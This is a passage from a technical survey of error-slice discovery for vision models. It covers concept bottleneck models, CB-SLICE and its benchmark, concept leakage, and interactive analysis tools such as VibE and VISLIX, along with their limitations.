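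A small λ lets the encoder distort the concepts if this improves the class predictions. On the bird photographs, the error rate was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, all three bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network.

The main attraction for error analysis is *intervention*, in which an analyst overwrites one concept, for example by changing "bone spur" from 0.8 to 0, and reruns the predictor to see whether the diagnosis changes. This is easier than the causal test of Goyal and colleagues because it doesn't require editing the image, but it changes only the network's estimate of the concept. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee concepts with their true values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

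### From errors to named slices

CB-SLICE starts with the validation images that the bottleneck misclassifies and ignores the rest. It scores each concept by how much the class prediction should change if somebody overwrote the concept. The score comes from Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*:

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ × KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).

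Here ŷ is the original distribution over the classes, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the distributions after setting concept i to 0 and 1, respectively. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), summed over the classes, is zero when the distributions are the same and larger the more they differ.

Suppose the bottleneck mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, and its encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.7. Konforti and colleagues round each concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor, so the predictor receives a 1. Say that it then gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, which would fall to 0.3 if the concept were 0. Setting the concept to 1 changes nothing, so only the other term remains:

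T = 0.3 × [0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1)] = 0.3 × 1.03 = 0.31.

If the encoder had given the wrong size a probability of 99%, the score would be only 0.01 × 1.03, or about 0.01, although correcting the concept would still change the class. The ranking therefore places concepts with uncertain predictions above those with wrong predictions of high probability. That made sense for Shin and colleagues, who wanted to choose which concepts an expert should check in a new image, before the true values are known. But CB-SLICE works on images that have concept labels, so it could insert the true values and measure the change. Averaging over many images reduces this problem, since an encoder that gives a wrong value high probability on some images will often give less certain predictions on others.

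For each true class, CB-SLICE averages the scores and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts. In a test on bird images with 116 concepts, this filter improved the slices.

The next step groups the images by the *logits* of the remaining concepts, h = log(ĉ/(1 − ĉ)). A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a probability of 0.99 has a logit of about 4.6. Like Domino, CB-SLICE fits a Gaussian mixture, but to concepts rather than CLIP embeddings. It minimises

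L = L_GMM + w × (L_true + L_pred).

L_GMM is low when the mixture fits the logits well. The other two losses come from two small classifiers that receive only an image's probabilities of belonging to each slice. One predicts the image's true concepts and the other predicts the encoder's output, and the weight w sets how much these two losses count. If a slice contained both real 2s and handwritten 3s that the encoder misclassified as 2s, the logits might all be similar, but the true concepts would differ, which would raise L_true. The two losses therefore favour slices whose images share the same mistake.

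To describe a slice, CB-SLICE overwrites the concepts again and measures how much an image's slice membership changes. The formula is the same as for T, but with slice probabilities instead of class probabilities. The concepts with the largest average effect become the slice's keywords. Each keyword shows whether the encoder predicted the concept as present or absent, and a colour shows whether that prediction was right.

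A keyword chosen this way shows what separates a slice from the other slices, which is not necessarily what caused its errors. Imagine two slices of landbirds that the network misclassifies because of their apparent size, one with red birds and one with brown birds. Colour would distinguish the slices, but correcting it might not change any class predictions. The filter in the first step makes this less likely but does not rule it out. One could check whether the keywords caused the errors by setting them to their true values and counting how many images in the slice the predictor then gets right, but Konforti and colleagues judge the keywords by examples.

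Finally, CB-SLICE ranks the slices by

SI = ρ × ½ × [MC + (1 + SC)/2].

*Misprediction coherence* (MC) is 1 if the network assigned all the slice's images to the same wrong class and 0 if it spread them evenly over the classes. *Semantic compactness* (SC) is the average cosine similarity between the images' logits and the slice's centre. The factor ρ = 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the number of images, lowers the score of small slices. With τ = 10, a slice of 20 images with MC = 1 and SC = 0.8 scores 0.86 × ½ × (1 + 0.9), or about 0.82. Because the slices contain only errors, the ranking doesn't include an error rate, and an analyst still has to find out how often the network is right on similar images.

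### The benchmark

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with two known error slices each:

- Waterbirds, where the weak groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.
- CelebA, where the network predicts a person's sex from the other 39 attributes. One weak group is blond men. The paper's text gives the other as women with heavy makeup, but its table of accuracies marks women without lipstick.
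- MetaShift, with cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The weak groups are outdoor cats and indoor dogs.
- MNIST-Sum, where the network adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. In 90% of the pairs with two 1s, the digits are red. The weak groups are the remaining pairs of 1s and the pairs of 2s, which are rare.

The comparison methods were Domino, Spotlight, plain K-means, HiBug2 (which received the true concept labels) and GEORGE, which clusters a two-dimensional projection of the network's embeddings within each class. Besides precision-at-10, the researchers report *matched ground-truth group frequency* (MGF). For each known slice, they take the discovered slice with the highest precision-at-10 and compute

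MGF = |discovered ∩ known| / |discovered|,

averaged over the known slices. If 30 of the 40 images in the matched slice belong to the known one, the value is 0.75. Unlike precision-at-10, MGF counts every image in the slice, but a method can still score well by finding only a small, pure part of a weakness.

The table gives precision-at-10 followed by MGF for a sequentially trained bottleneck, averaged over five random seeds.

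| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
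| K-means | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

CB-SLICE and GEORGE have nearly equal precision on MetaShift, and Domino's precision is slightly lower than CB-SLICE's on Waterbirds. With a jointly trained bottleneck, CB-SLICE leads Domino by more on Waterbirds, 0.83 to 0.62.

Part of CB-SLICE's advantage comes from looking only at errors, while the other methods also have to deal with thousands of correctly classified images. Based on the published group sizes and accuracies, simply sorting the sequential bottleneck's errors by true class would give an MGF of 0.59 on Waterbirds, where about 28 of the 31 misclassified landbirds are on water and 23 of the 84 misclassified waterbirds are on land. The same calculation gives 0.61 on MetaShift and 0.66 on MNIST-Sum. This sorting beats every method in the table except CB-SLICE on Waterbirds and MNIST-Sum, and only CB-SLICE and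 GEORGE do better on MetaShift. It would do much worse on the men in CelebA, since only about 13% of the misclassified men are blond. CB-SLICE therefore improves on sorting by class, but by much less than the comparison with Domino suggests.

The number of slices also matters because both measures use the best-matching slice, so a method that returns more slices has more chances of a good match. On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE used 10 slices and Domino used 4. Konforti and colleagues chose Domino's number using a general measure of how well clusters separate, whereas Domino's own developers fitted 25 slices.

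### Misread concepts and rare combinations

CB-SLICE is most useful for showing which part of the bottleneck failed. If the encoder mispredicted a concept, the predictor may have worked correctly on incorrect input. If all the concepts were right, the error must come from the predictor.

One MNIST-Sum slice contains pairs of 3s that the network added up to 5. Its keywords show that the encoder predicted a 2 on the right and ruled out a 3. More varied examples of handwritten 3s might help.

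In another slice, the encoder correctly recognised two non-red 1s, but the predictor got the sum wrong. The training data had plenty of 1s on either side but only 25 pairs of non-red 1s, and the bottleneck got every such pair in the validation set wrong. Similarly, about 1.5% of the men in CelebA and 22% of the women have blond hair and no big nose, and the predictor classified such men as women. In these cases the encoder does not need improving, and an engineer should collect more examples of the rare combination.

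The Waterbirds example is harder to interpret. In one slice, the network mistook landbirds for waterbirds after the encoder wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the images with this label show waterbirds, so the label is useful for the predictor to rely on. Konforti and colleagues argue that the water background can't be the whole explanation, because the network correctly classifies about 80% of landbirds on water.

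The encoder may have got the size wrong because it relied on the lake, since it is hard to judge the size of a bird pasted into another scene. Koh and colleagues showed that backgrounds can affect concept predictions. They trained bottlenecks on birds with a different type of background for each species, then shuffled the backgrounds in the test set. About 7% of the concept predictions were wrong, compared with 3% on the original photographs. If the lake led to "medium size" and "medium size" led to "waterbird", the keyword describes only the last step. An analyst could test this by pasting the same bird into a forest and checking whether the predicted size changes.

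The concept labels may also be wrong. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same labels, and Waterbirds uses their concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that some photographs therefore have labels for parts that aren't visible. If a bird faces away from the camera and the encoder finds no black bill, this counts as an error even though the bill is hidden.

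### Missing concepts and leakage

In every benchmark dataset, the bottleneck's concepts included the attribute responsible for the known weakness. Waterbirds had four concepts for backgrounds, CelebA had hair colour, MetaShift had "indoor" and "outdoor", and MNIST-Sum had "red". The results therefore don't show what CB-SLICE would find if the relevant concept were missing.

The clustering might find nothing if, for example, MNIST-Sum had no "red" concept and the encoder recognised the digits correctly. The predictor would then receive the same input for a red pair of 1s and an uncoloured pair, so it would give the same answer for both. Since its training data would include 250 pairs of 1s, that answer would probably be right. The bottleneck model would no longer have the weakness, but an ordinary network, which gets only 36% of the uncoloured pairs right, still would.

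This assumes that the colour can't reach the predictor in some other way. In practice it may, because concept probabilities often carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers call this *leakage*. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the condition for one form of it as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The network's version of the concept, Ĉᵢ, contains more information about the class Y than the true concept Cᵢ does.

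In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck model to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", although neither the training data nor the test data contained any 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so the predictor should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time, even though the encoder had learned the concepts without any information about the task. The predictor could use the concept probabilities, which still reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5.

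Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment, the task was to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A network that received the true values of these two concepts had an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, because its two concepts also carried information about the third number. An analyst tracing an error in such a bottleneck could blame one of its concepts for the effect of a concept it lacks.

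Konforti and colleagues round the concepts for this reason. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.30 both become 0, so the predictor receives the same input in either case. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to about 50% on two-class tasks with uninformative concepts, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts can encode a surprising amount of information about the data. The 116 concepts for Waterbirds are more than enough for this to happen, especially in joint training, where the class loss can push a concept's probability across the rounding threshold.

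Rounding also creates a mismatch within CB-SLICE, which clusters the unrounded logits. The predictor receives the same value for two images with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 for a concept, but the images can end up in different slices. The slices can therefore reflect information that had no influence on the predicted class.

A simple test for leakage is to replace all the concepts with their true values. Accuracy should rise or stay the same, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats a drop as a sign that the predictor relies on something other than the concepts. One of Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray bottleneck models, trained with a very small λ, failed this test because its error rose slightly.

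Espinosa Zarlenga, who also worked on CB-SLICE, argues that some leakage is desirable because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the 200 bird species, a bottleneck designed to prevent leakage was right 48% of the time. Another, with 500 extra units that had no assigned meaning, reached 73%. It still responded well to interventions, because its training penalized wrong class predictions made when all the concepts were set to their true values. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, a partial explanation is better when it comes from an accurate model.

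That is a good argument for using leaky bottlenecks to make predictions, but a weaker one for using them to find faults. If the 500 unnamed units cause a failure, CB-SLICE has no named concept to describe it. Without those units, the failure may not occur, as in the "red" example. In both cases, the analyst needs another method to find the missing concept.

### Whether the bottleneck fails like the original network

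Most networks in use are not concept bottlenecks, so the analyst has to train one and hope that it fails in the same way as the original network. Konforti and colleagues report accuracy on the known slices for both their bottlenecks and ordinary networks with the same image-processing layers.

| Known slice | Ordinary network | Sequential bottleneck | Joint bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on water | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
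| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |
| Blond men | 95.6% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Women without lipstick | 95.1% | 68.4% | 70.7% |

The numbers are similar only for landbirds on water. Of the 50 outdoor cats in the validation set, the joint bottleneck misclassified 31 and the ordinary network 16, so the ordinary network did not make at least 15 of the bottleneck's errors, or about half. For women without lipstick, the share is at least 83%. CB-SLICE can explain the bottleneck's errors correctly and still reveal little about the ordinary network, which is the one that needs fixing.

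Even with equal error rates, the two models might fail on different images. A bottleneck built to explain another network needs to meet a stricter standard, and *SurroCBM* (2023) requires the bottleneck's predictions to closely match the original network's. For error analysis, it would make sense to measure agreement specifically on the misclassified images, and to discard slices that the original network classifies accurately.

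Konforti and colleagues trained the joint bottlenecks for 400 passes through the data, compared with 25 for the ordinary networks, but at 3 milliseconds per batch of 32 images, training takes less than two hours even for CelebA. Providing concept labels is a larger burden than computing, because the bottleneck needs them for the training images as well as the test images.

The researchers acknowledge that CB-SLICE depends on complete and accurate concept labels and may work less well without them. They answer the other objections by arguing that training a separate model to analyse failures is increasingly common, that bottlenecks are catching up with ordinary networks in accuracy, and that one can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network.

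Building on an existing network seems the best way to keep the errors similar, because its image-processing layers stay fixed. But the class predictor is still new, and the concepts may be meaningless. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in such bottlenecks with random combinations of the network's activations. These classifiers were almost as accurate as those with the same number of real concepts, because enough random combinations preserve most of the information in the activations.

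They also tested bottlenecks that learned their concepts from CLIP's labels, using artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. One of these bottlenecks classified 99% of the shapes correctly but got only 56% of the concepts right. When they instead corrupted a quarter of the true labels at random, 98% of the learned concepts were right. Random mistakes mostly cancel out during training, while CLIP's mistakes follow patterns that the bottleneck learns. Simple shapes are unusual images for CLIP, so it may do better on photographs. Still, CLIP supplied the concept labels for MetaShift, so a "misread" concept in that dataset means that the encoder and CLIP disagree, and either could be wrong.

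## Inspecting and naming groups of errors in an interactive tool

Whichever method groups the errors, an analyst has to look at the images in each group, decide what they have in common, and judge whether the model, the labels or the grouping is at fault. Analysts do this in tools that show metrics, plots and images side by side. In newer tools, a language model writes the first description of each group.

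### What the displays are for

Analysts usually start with an overview of the model's metrics. In ScrutinAI, the tool from Haedecke and colleagues, they can adjust the detector's confidence threshold and see how the metrics change. At a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian whom the detector located with a confidence of 0.48 counts as missed, and so does one for whom it proposed no box. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would recover only the first pedestrian.

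A histogram shows how the errors are distributed, which an average hides. If a detector's boxes overlap the true ones by 0.72 on average, it may be drawing every box slightly wrong, or it may be drawing 80% of them almost perfectly, with an overlap of 0.9, and missing the rest completely. A distinct group of failures is likely only in the second case.

A scatter plot shows two attributes, such as a pedestrian's position and size. With *linked brushing*, the analyst draws a box or a loop around some points in one plot, and the other plots highlight the same items. Suppose an analyst selects the large pedestrians that a detector missed. If these cluster at low sun angles in a second plot, while pedestrians in general do not, glare is worth investigating. The analyst needs both plots to see this pattern because neither shows both size and sun angle.

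A selected group is hard to interpret on its own, so *VibE* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) draws the group's histogram in blue over the whole dataset's histogram in grey.

Summary tables can also act as filters. *Spatial Action Review* (2026) presents a dashboard for models that answer questions about electron microscope images and mark the relevant places. One of its tables counts how often the answers and the marks were right. Clicking on the cell for right answers with wrong marks fills the review queue with those images. They would all count as successes in a score based on answers alone.

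Text queries select images by conditions that are awkward to specify with a mouse. In ScrutinAI, a query filters a table of recorded properties, so it returns exactly the rows that match. VibE compares the query with the images in CLIP's embedding space. It can search for properties that nobody recorded, but some of the results will be wrong.

The image view lets the analyst look at the images behind the numbers. When the predicted and true boxes are drawn over the photograph, the analyst can often see at once whether the model or the label is wrong. In ScrutinAI, pointing at a synthetic pedestrian also shows the identifier of its type. An analyst might then notice that the only pedestrians with a certain hat are copies of one figure, so the hat may not be what causes the errors.

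VibE keeps a history of every cluster and search the analyst has examined, so the analyst can reload them or compare them with each other. The history also records how many ideas the analyst tried before finding one that seemed to work, which matters because some groups will look bad by chance.

### The cycle

Haedecke and colleagues describe the analyst's work as a cycle. The analyst notices a pattern, states a hypothesis about it, filters the data for relevant images and inspects them. The images may support the hypothesis, contradict it or suggest a narrower one, which starts another round. The analyst then reports the findings to the people responsible for the model, the data and the metrics, who may repair something or add a property to the table for the next round.

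Yuan and colleagues interviewed seven engineers with 4 to 11 years of experience who develop vision models at a technology company. Once these engineers had a plausible explanation for some errors, they seldom tested it on similar images. They usually changed the model, the data or the metric and checked whether the results improved.

One reason was that they had no easy way to find similar images. An engineer who worked on face reconstruction described spending one to two hours manually picking out photographs with a particular facial feature. Another had looked at the burgers that a food detector located badly and found other dishes in the background of every picture, but could not tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither had caused the problem.

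These mistakes can waste other teams' work. The engineers often needed those teams to collect or label more images, and had to justify the request with examples.

### The 40 missed pedestrians

Haedecke and colleagues demonstrated the cycle on an unfinished version of a pedestrian detector, trained on synthetic street scenes. Pedestrians close to the car matter most for avoiding collisions, so each pedestrian in the data has a safety category, with category 1 the most critical. The analysts queried the table for category 1 pedestrians who were listed as unoccluded but whom the detector had missed, and found 40.

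They suspected that the pedestrians' horizontal position mattered and plotted it. All but four stood at the edges of the images. ScrutinAI's plots include correlation coefficients, but a coefficient can easily miss a pattern like this. If a detector fails equally often at the left and right edges, the correlation between position and failure is about zero.

The image view then showed that the frame had cut off most of the pedestrians at the edges, leaving them barely visible. They passed the filter for unoccluded pedestrians, presumably because nothing in the scene stood in front of them. An analyst who had looked only at the plot might have concluded that the detector was weak at the edges and collected more training images of people there.

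A second scatter plot, of position against the number of visible pixels, separated pedestrians who were barely visible at the edges of the image from those who were easy to see. Some of the missed pedestrians were large, and one stood in the middle of the image. The analysts selected the large ones in the plot and opened the pictures. The detector had missed the large pedestrian in plain view, although it had found people sitting in a tree or hiding behind one.

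The 40 misses therefore included two problems. The safety category was unfair where it required the detector to find people who were almost invisible, which is for the maintainers of the data and metrics to correct. The other problem, missing a large pedestrian in the middle of the picture, is a weakness of the model. Haedecke and colleagues reported both problems and say that this led to improvements in the project's next release.

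The evidence for the unfair annotation is strong because the images show how little of these people is visible. The evidence about large pedestrians is much weaker because it comes from a few cases. The query also returned only misses, so it cannot show whether the detector does worse at the edges. For example, if 360 of 400 category 1 pedestrians stood at the edges, 36 misses there and 4 elsewhere would give the same 10% miss rate in both places.

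To find out whether the large pedestrian is part of a group, an analyst needs more pictures like it, including ones the detector got right. In a 2023 version of ScrutinAI, Haedecke and colleagues added a search for images similar to a chosen one.

### Candidate causes from captions

VibE is for images that lack the detailed table of properties that ScrutinAI needs. It produces groups and suggestions in five steps:

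1. CLIP computes an embedding for each image, and an algorithm such as K-means clusters the embeddings. VibE can rank the clusters by average error.
2. LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model that runs on the company's own computers, writes a caption for every image.
3. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads the captions of the images nearest the centre of a cluster, as many as fit into its input, and summarises them, in up to 15 words for the table of clusters.
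4. GPT-4o then receives the captions of the ten worst and the ten best images in the cluster and proposes ten concepts that are more typical of the worst.
5. VibE ranks these concepts by how well they separate the two sets.

The contrast in the fourth step is useful because a summary describes what the whole cluster shares, including the images on which the model does well. In the burger example, every burger the model located badly had other dishes around it. Comparing these images with ones where the model located the burger well would show whether other dishes are just as common there. The step doesn't help if the model does about equally well on every image in the cluster.

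The score in the fifth step is an AUROC, the same measure as the AUC for the chest X-rays. Pairing each of the 10 worst images with each of the 10 best gives 100 pairs. The score is the share of these pairs in which CLIP places the worse image closer to the phrase. If "objects with holes" is closer to the worse image in 85 pairs, it scores 0.85.

These scores are too optimistic because VibE calculates them on the same 20 images that suggested the concepts. GPT-4o chose the phrases based on differences between the captions of those images, so even phrases unrelated to the errors would score fairly well. With ten images on each side, the score of an unrelated phrase varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the best of ten independent phrases would average about 0.70. The ranking can help an analyst decide what to look at first, but a fair score requires other images, such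 as the rest of the cluster.

A low score can also result from CLIP's own limitations. Yuan and colleagues found that CLIP handles negation and numbers badly, as in "not wearing hat" and "two bananas". A correct suggestion containing a negation or number could end up at the bottom of the list, and searching for it would return the wrong pictures.

### Plant pots and market fruit

Yuan and colleagues tested VibE with six engineers, two for each of three models. One model, Zero123++, takes a picture of an object and generates views of it from other angles. The engineers ran it on 1,030 scanned household items and measured how much the generated views differed from the real ones.

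One engineer divided the items into 20 clusters and opened cluster 19, which contained vases and other containers with high errors. The model often got their shape wrong. VibE suggested "objects with holes or cutouts", but few of the items this search returned were in the cluster. The engineer narrowed the query to "plant container with hole", meaning pots with drainage holes. This returned 22 items. Seven were in cluster 19, including the ones with the cluster's highest errors.

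Cluster 19 and the 22 search results both had significantly higher errors than the dataset as a whole. Without the items that appeared in both, the cluster's errors were no longer significantly higher. The engineer concluded that pots with holes could account for the cluster's high errors.

This conclusion is plausible, but the removal test is weaker than it looks. Removing the worst items from any group lowers its average error. In a cluster of 50 items with normally distributed errors, removing the worst seven lowers the average by about a quarter of a standard deviation, nearly twice its standard error. A modest excess can therefore disappear regardless of what the seven items have in common. The smaller group also makes a real excess harder to detect. The 15 pots outside the cluster would be a better test, because the hypothesis was not based on them.

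The other engineer who examined this model found that a toy car with a bunny on top came out badly because the model had received a picture of it from below. The engineer recognised the problem from experience with the model, and a search for objects would probably have missed it. VibE represented each item by the average of its CLIP embeddings from 56 angles, which removes most of the information about the viewpoint, so failures caused by an unhelpful angle would be scattered across the clusters.

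In a test of an object detector on 4,905 everyday photographs, the worst cluster showed mostly fruit in markets and streets. An engineer looked at the bounding boxes and saw that the labels were inconsistent. Some marked single bananas and others whole piles, and the predictions varied in the same way. A search for "fruit in market" covered 77 of the 109 images in the cluster, and the other 32 did not differ significantly from the dataset. As in the pedestrian case, the group had a clear description that did not reveal the labelling problem.

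A summary can also be accurate but misleading. According to the summary, the worst cluster for a network that reconstructs faces consisted mostly of people wearing headscarves and glasses, but most of the pictures showed the same woman at different events. Fifty photographs of one person are poor evidence about headscarves in general, so the engineer searched the whole collection for "headscarf, hat" and for "glasses", and found higher errors for both. In some reconstructions, the network had turned a red hat into red hair.

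Five of the six engineers formed hypotheses from the generated summaries, while one preferred to look at the pictures. The engineers particularly valued the search and the comparison of good with bad examples. They found VibE helpful for producing explanations, but each explored it for only 15 to 20 minutes, and nobody used a different tool for comparison. The true causes of the errors were also unknown, so the study could not show how many of the explanations were right.

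### Groups of detections in VISLIX

Whole-image embeddings work poorly for studying a detector, because one street scene can contain ten cars that the detector found and one that it missed. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore clusters individual detections.

For each detection, VISLIX computes one embedding of the area inside the box and another of an area twice its size, then joins them. In one case, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car. Only the larger area showed that the barrels were in the sidecar of a motorcycle.

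VISLIX clusters only the errors, which are false alarms and missed objects. It uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves isolated errors out, whereas K-means puts every point in a cluster. To calculate error rates, VISLIX then adds nearby correct detections to each slice. It averages the distance from each error in the slice to its nearest neighbour, and adds every correct detection that is less than this distance from one of the errors.

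The rates depend heavily on this rule. If the errors in a slice are nearly identical, the distance is very small and few correct detections can join the slice, so it looks bad partly because it is compact.

The descriptions come from a conversation between two models:

1. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers fixed questions about the box and its surroundings, such as what the main object is and what the weather and lighting are like.
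2. GPT-3.5, a language model that receives only these answers, asks up to ten more questions about the picture.
3. GPT-3.5 writes a short explanation of the error.
4. It then summarises the explanations of all the errors in the slice, leaving out those that differ most from the rest.

The explanations took about an hour to produce for a dog detector and more than 14 hours for a person detector, which had many more errors. Once they are ready, summarising a new slice takes under two seconds, so an analyst can try out ideas quickly.

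The slices appear on a map divided into small squares, which are darker where there are more errors. Yan and colleagues first tried a smooth version, but it coloured areas that contained no images, which misled people when they selected a region.

### Testing a new slice

One of the two ways to create a slice in VISLIX is to brush over part of the map. An expert examining the person detector noticed a dense patch that the algorithm had not returned as a slice, and brushed over it. Many of the pictures in the new slice showed people with horses. The detector's precision on the slice, meaning the share of its boxes that were right, was only 0.32.

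The other way is to type a description. An expert who had seen some snow in the car detector's errors searched for "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted the similarity threshold until the slice contained 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. For this slice, VISLIX gave the detector's precision as 0.38 and its recall (the share of real cars found) as 0.27. Across all its test images, the detector's precision was about 0.80 and its recall about 0.78.

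Snow may well make cars harder to detect, but this comparison does not test that fairly. The search compares the query with the written explanations, which only errors have. Correct detections join the slice only if their embeddings are close enough. The published rates imply that three did, since 3/(3 + 5) is 0.38 and 3/(3 + 8) is 0.27. Any other cars the detector found in snow would not have counted if they looked different from the missed ones. For a fair test, an analyst would have to find all the snowy pictures, regardless of the detector's results, and calculate the rates on those.

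### What the VISLIX study found

Six experts in driver-assistance systems tried VISLIX on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs. Each used it for half an hour on two of the detectors and rated the explanations for the other two. They agreed with 65% of the explanations, were neutral about 21% and disagreed with 14%.

Several experts found problems with the labels, as the engineers using VibE had. In a slice of errors at airports, VISLIX attributed the false alarms to the detector mistaking trucks and aeroplanes for cars. One expert pointed out that some of the detector's boxes did contain cars, which the annotator had not labelled.

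Yan and colleagues also compared the slices from VISLIX with those from AttributionScanner, the tool with the mosaic of artificial images, on the Waterbirds photographs. AttributionScanner found seven slices with an accuracy below 70%, six of which involved landbirds against water. VISLIX found five, which tended to contain particular species or settings, such as kingfishers near water. One of the five slices consisted of towhees in forests, wrongly labelled as waterbirds in the dataset. The two sets overlapped little, so an analyst who uses only one of the tools may miss much of what the other finds. A third interactive tool, ESCAPE, focuses on spurious correlations.

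### Invented and generic descriptions

Language models sometimes suggest causes that the pictures don't support. For one slice of dog detections, VISLIX attributed the errors to the detector mistaking towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that the detector had found only part of each dog, or that towels and pillows hid the rest. Most of the explanations for individual pictures were sound. They mentioned both the partial detection and the nearby towels, but GPT-3.5 apparently connected the two wrongly when summarising the explanations.

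Small objects caused similar trouble. The explanation for a slice of tiny chair detections listed "fabric, spheres, reflective surfaces, or wigs" as things the detector had confused with chairs. Yan and colleagues gave the language model the fraction of the image each box covered, but it often treated a tiny detection as a large part of the picture. They suggest showing the size to the analyst instead.

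Leaving out unusual explanations removes some of the vision-language model's mistakes. For a slice of buses, this filter discarded an explanation that described "a sunny day with a dark nighttime lighting condition". But it only works against mistakes that differ from picture to picture. If the model makes the same mistake about most of the pictures, the mistaken explanations are typical and stay in the summary.

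Generic descriptions are harder to notice because they are often true. At least six of the 24 slices for the person detector have explanations that combine occlusion with dark or dim lighting. An engineer can't tell from these how the slices differ or which images to collect. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they list occlusion and visibility as possible causes, and the fixed questions cover the lighting in every picture. The instructions also require GPT-3.5 to name the most likely reason for the errors, without the option to answer that the reason is unclear.

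A more basic problem is that VISLIX describes only errors. The detector may also have found many people who were partly hidden in dim rooms. Yan and colleagues propose adding correct detections for contrast, as VibE already does with its ten best images. But VibE's descriptions can also be vague, such as "people in various clothing", an example Yuan and colleagues give.

Replacing the older models in these tools with recent ones should reduce the number of invented objects. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that recent multimodal models describe pictures about as well as the best human describers, while earlier captioning models did worse than even the lowest-ranked people on one of two image collections. Better descriptions will not by themselves show why a detector failed, because even a perfect description contains no information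 about how the detector processed the picture.

One alternative is to write the descriptions first and then check them against the images. *GH-ESD* uses a language model to propose failures such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It then scores how well objects fit each description, including both correct detections and errors. On a benchmark with error slices defined by experts, 74% of its 102 descriptions were relevant to a known slice, and they covered 90% of the known slices. For the 3,666 combinations of attributes from HiBug2, the figures were 36% and 71%. A sentence can specify which object is in front, which is unclear from a list such as "bicycle, person, occluded". But Gemini 2.5 Pro judged relevance after helping to write the 102 descriptions, so it may have favoured its own way of describing things.

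Another option is short names that the analyst can check and correct. *VCR*, by Xu, Dhanani and colleagues, cuts images into segments, clusters them and names each cluster with CLIP. An analyst can open a cluster to see what its name covers. One called "blue_color" contains pieces of sky and sea, while "blue_color_6" contains advertising banners and portable toilets. The analyst can rename clusters, merge two that both show clouds, and then search for combinations of clusters on which a detector does badly. In one example, the detector's boxes for boats that overlapped a segment from a cloud cluster matched the true boxes much less closely than average, with an overlap score 0.52 lower.

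VCR can also search for images in which a concept is absent, such as cars without visible wheels. Missing things are hard to notice in a picture, so the tool displays such a slice next to its counterpart in which the concept is present. The names that Xu and colleagues give to slices are less informative than sentences, but they don't imply causes.

Even when an AI agent operates the whole tool, people still need to check its conclusions. *WidgetVA* (2026) tested agents on tasks with linked displays and counted how often they brought up the right evidence but gave a wrong answer. This happened in 3.8% of attempts with a GPT model, 13.5% with Gemini and 16.8% with Qwen. In one task, Qwen selected the correct region, which contained 36 records for men and 8 for women, but answered only "Male" when the question asked for a comparison.

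### Keeping images private

Companies and hospitals are often not allowed to send their images to an outside provider. VibE and VISLIX both run the vision-language model on local computers and send only text to the language model. Yuan and colleagues also gave VibE a function that blurs personal details before an engineer shares images with coworkers. They designed the tool so that a company can replace any of the models in it, for example with a language model that runs locally.

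Captions can still reveal who is in an image. A caption may repeat a name from a badge or describe a person and an event in enough detail to identify the person, and a set of captions about the same woman giving speeches would make her easier to identify. A cautious analyst would therefore check a sample of captions before sending any to an external language model, or run the language model in-house as well.

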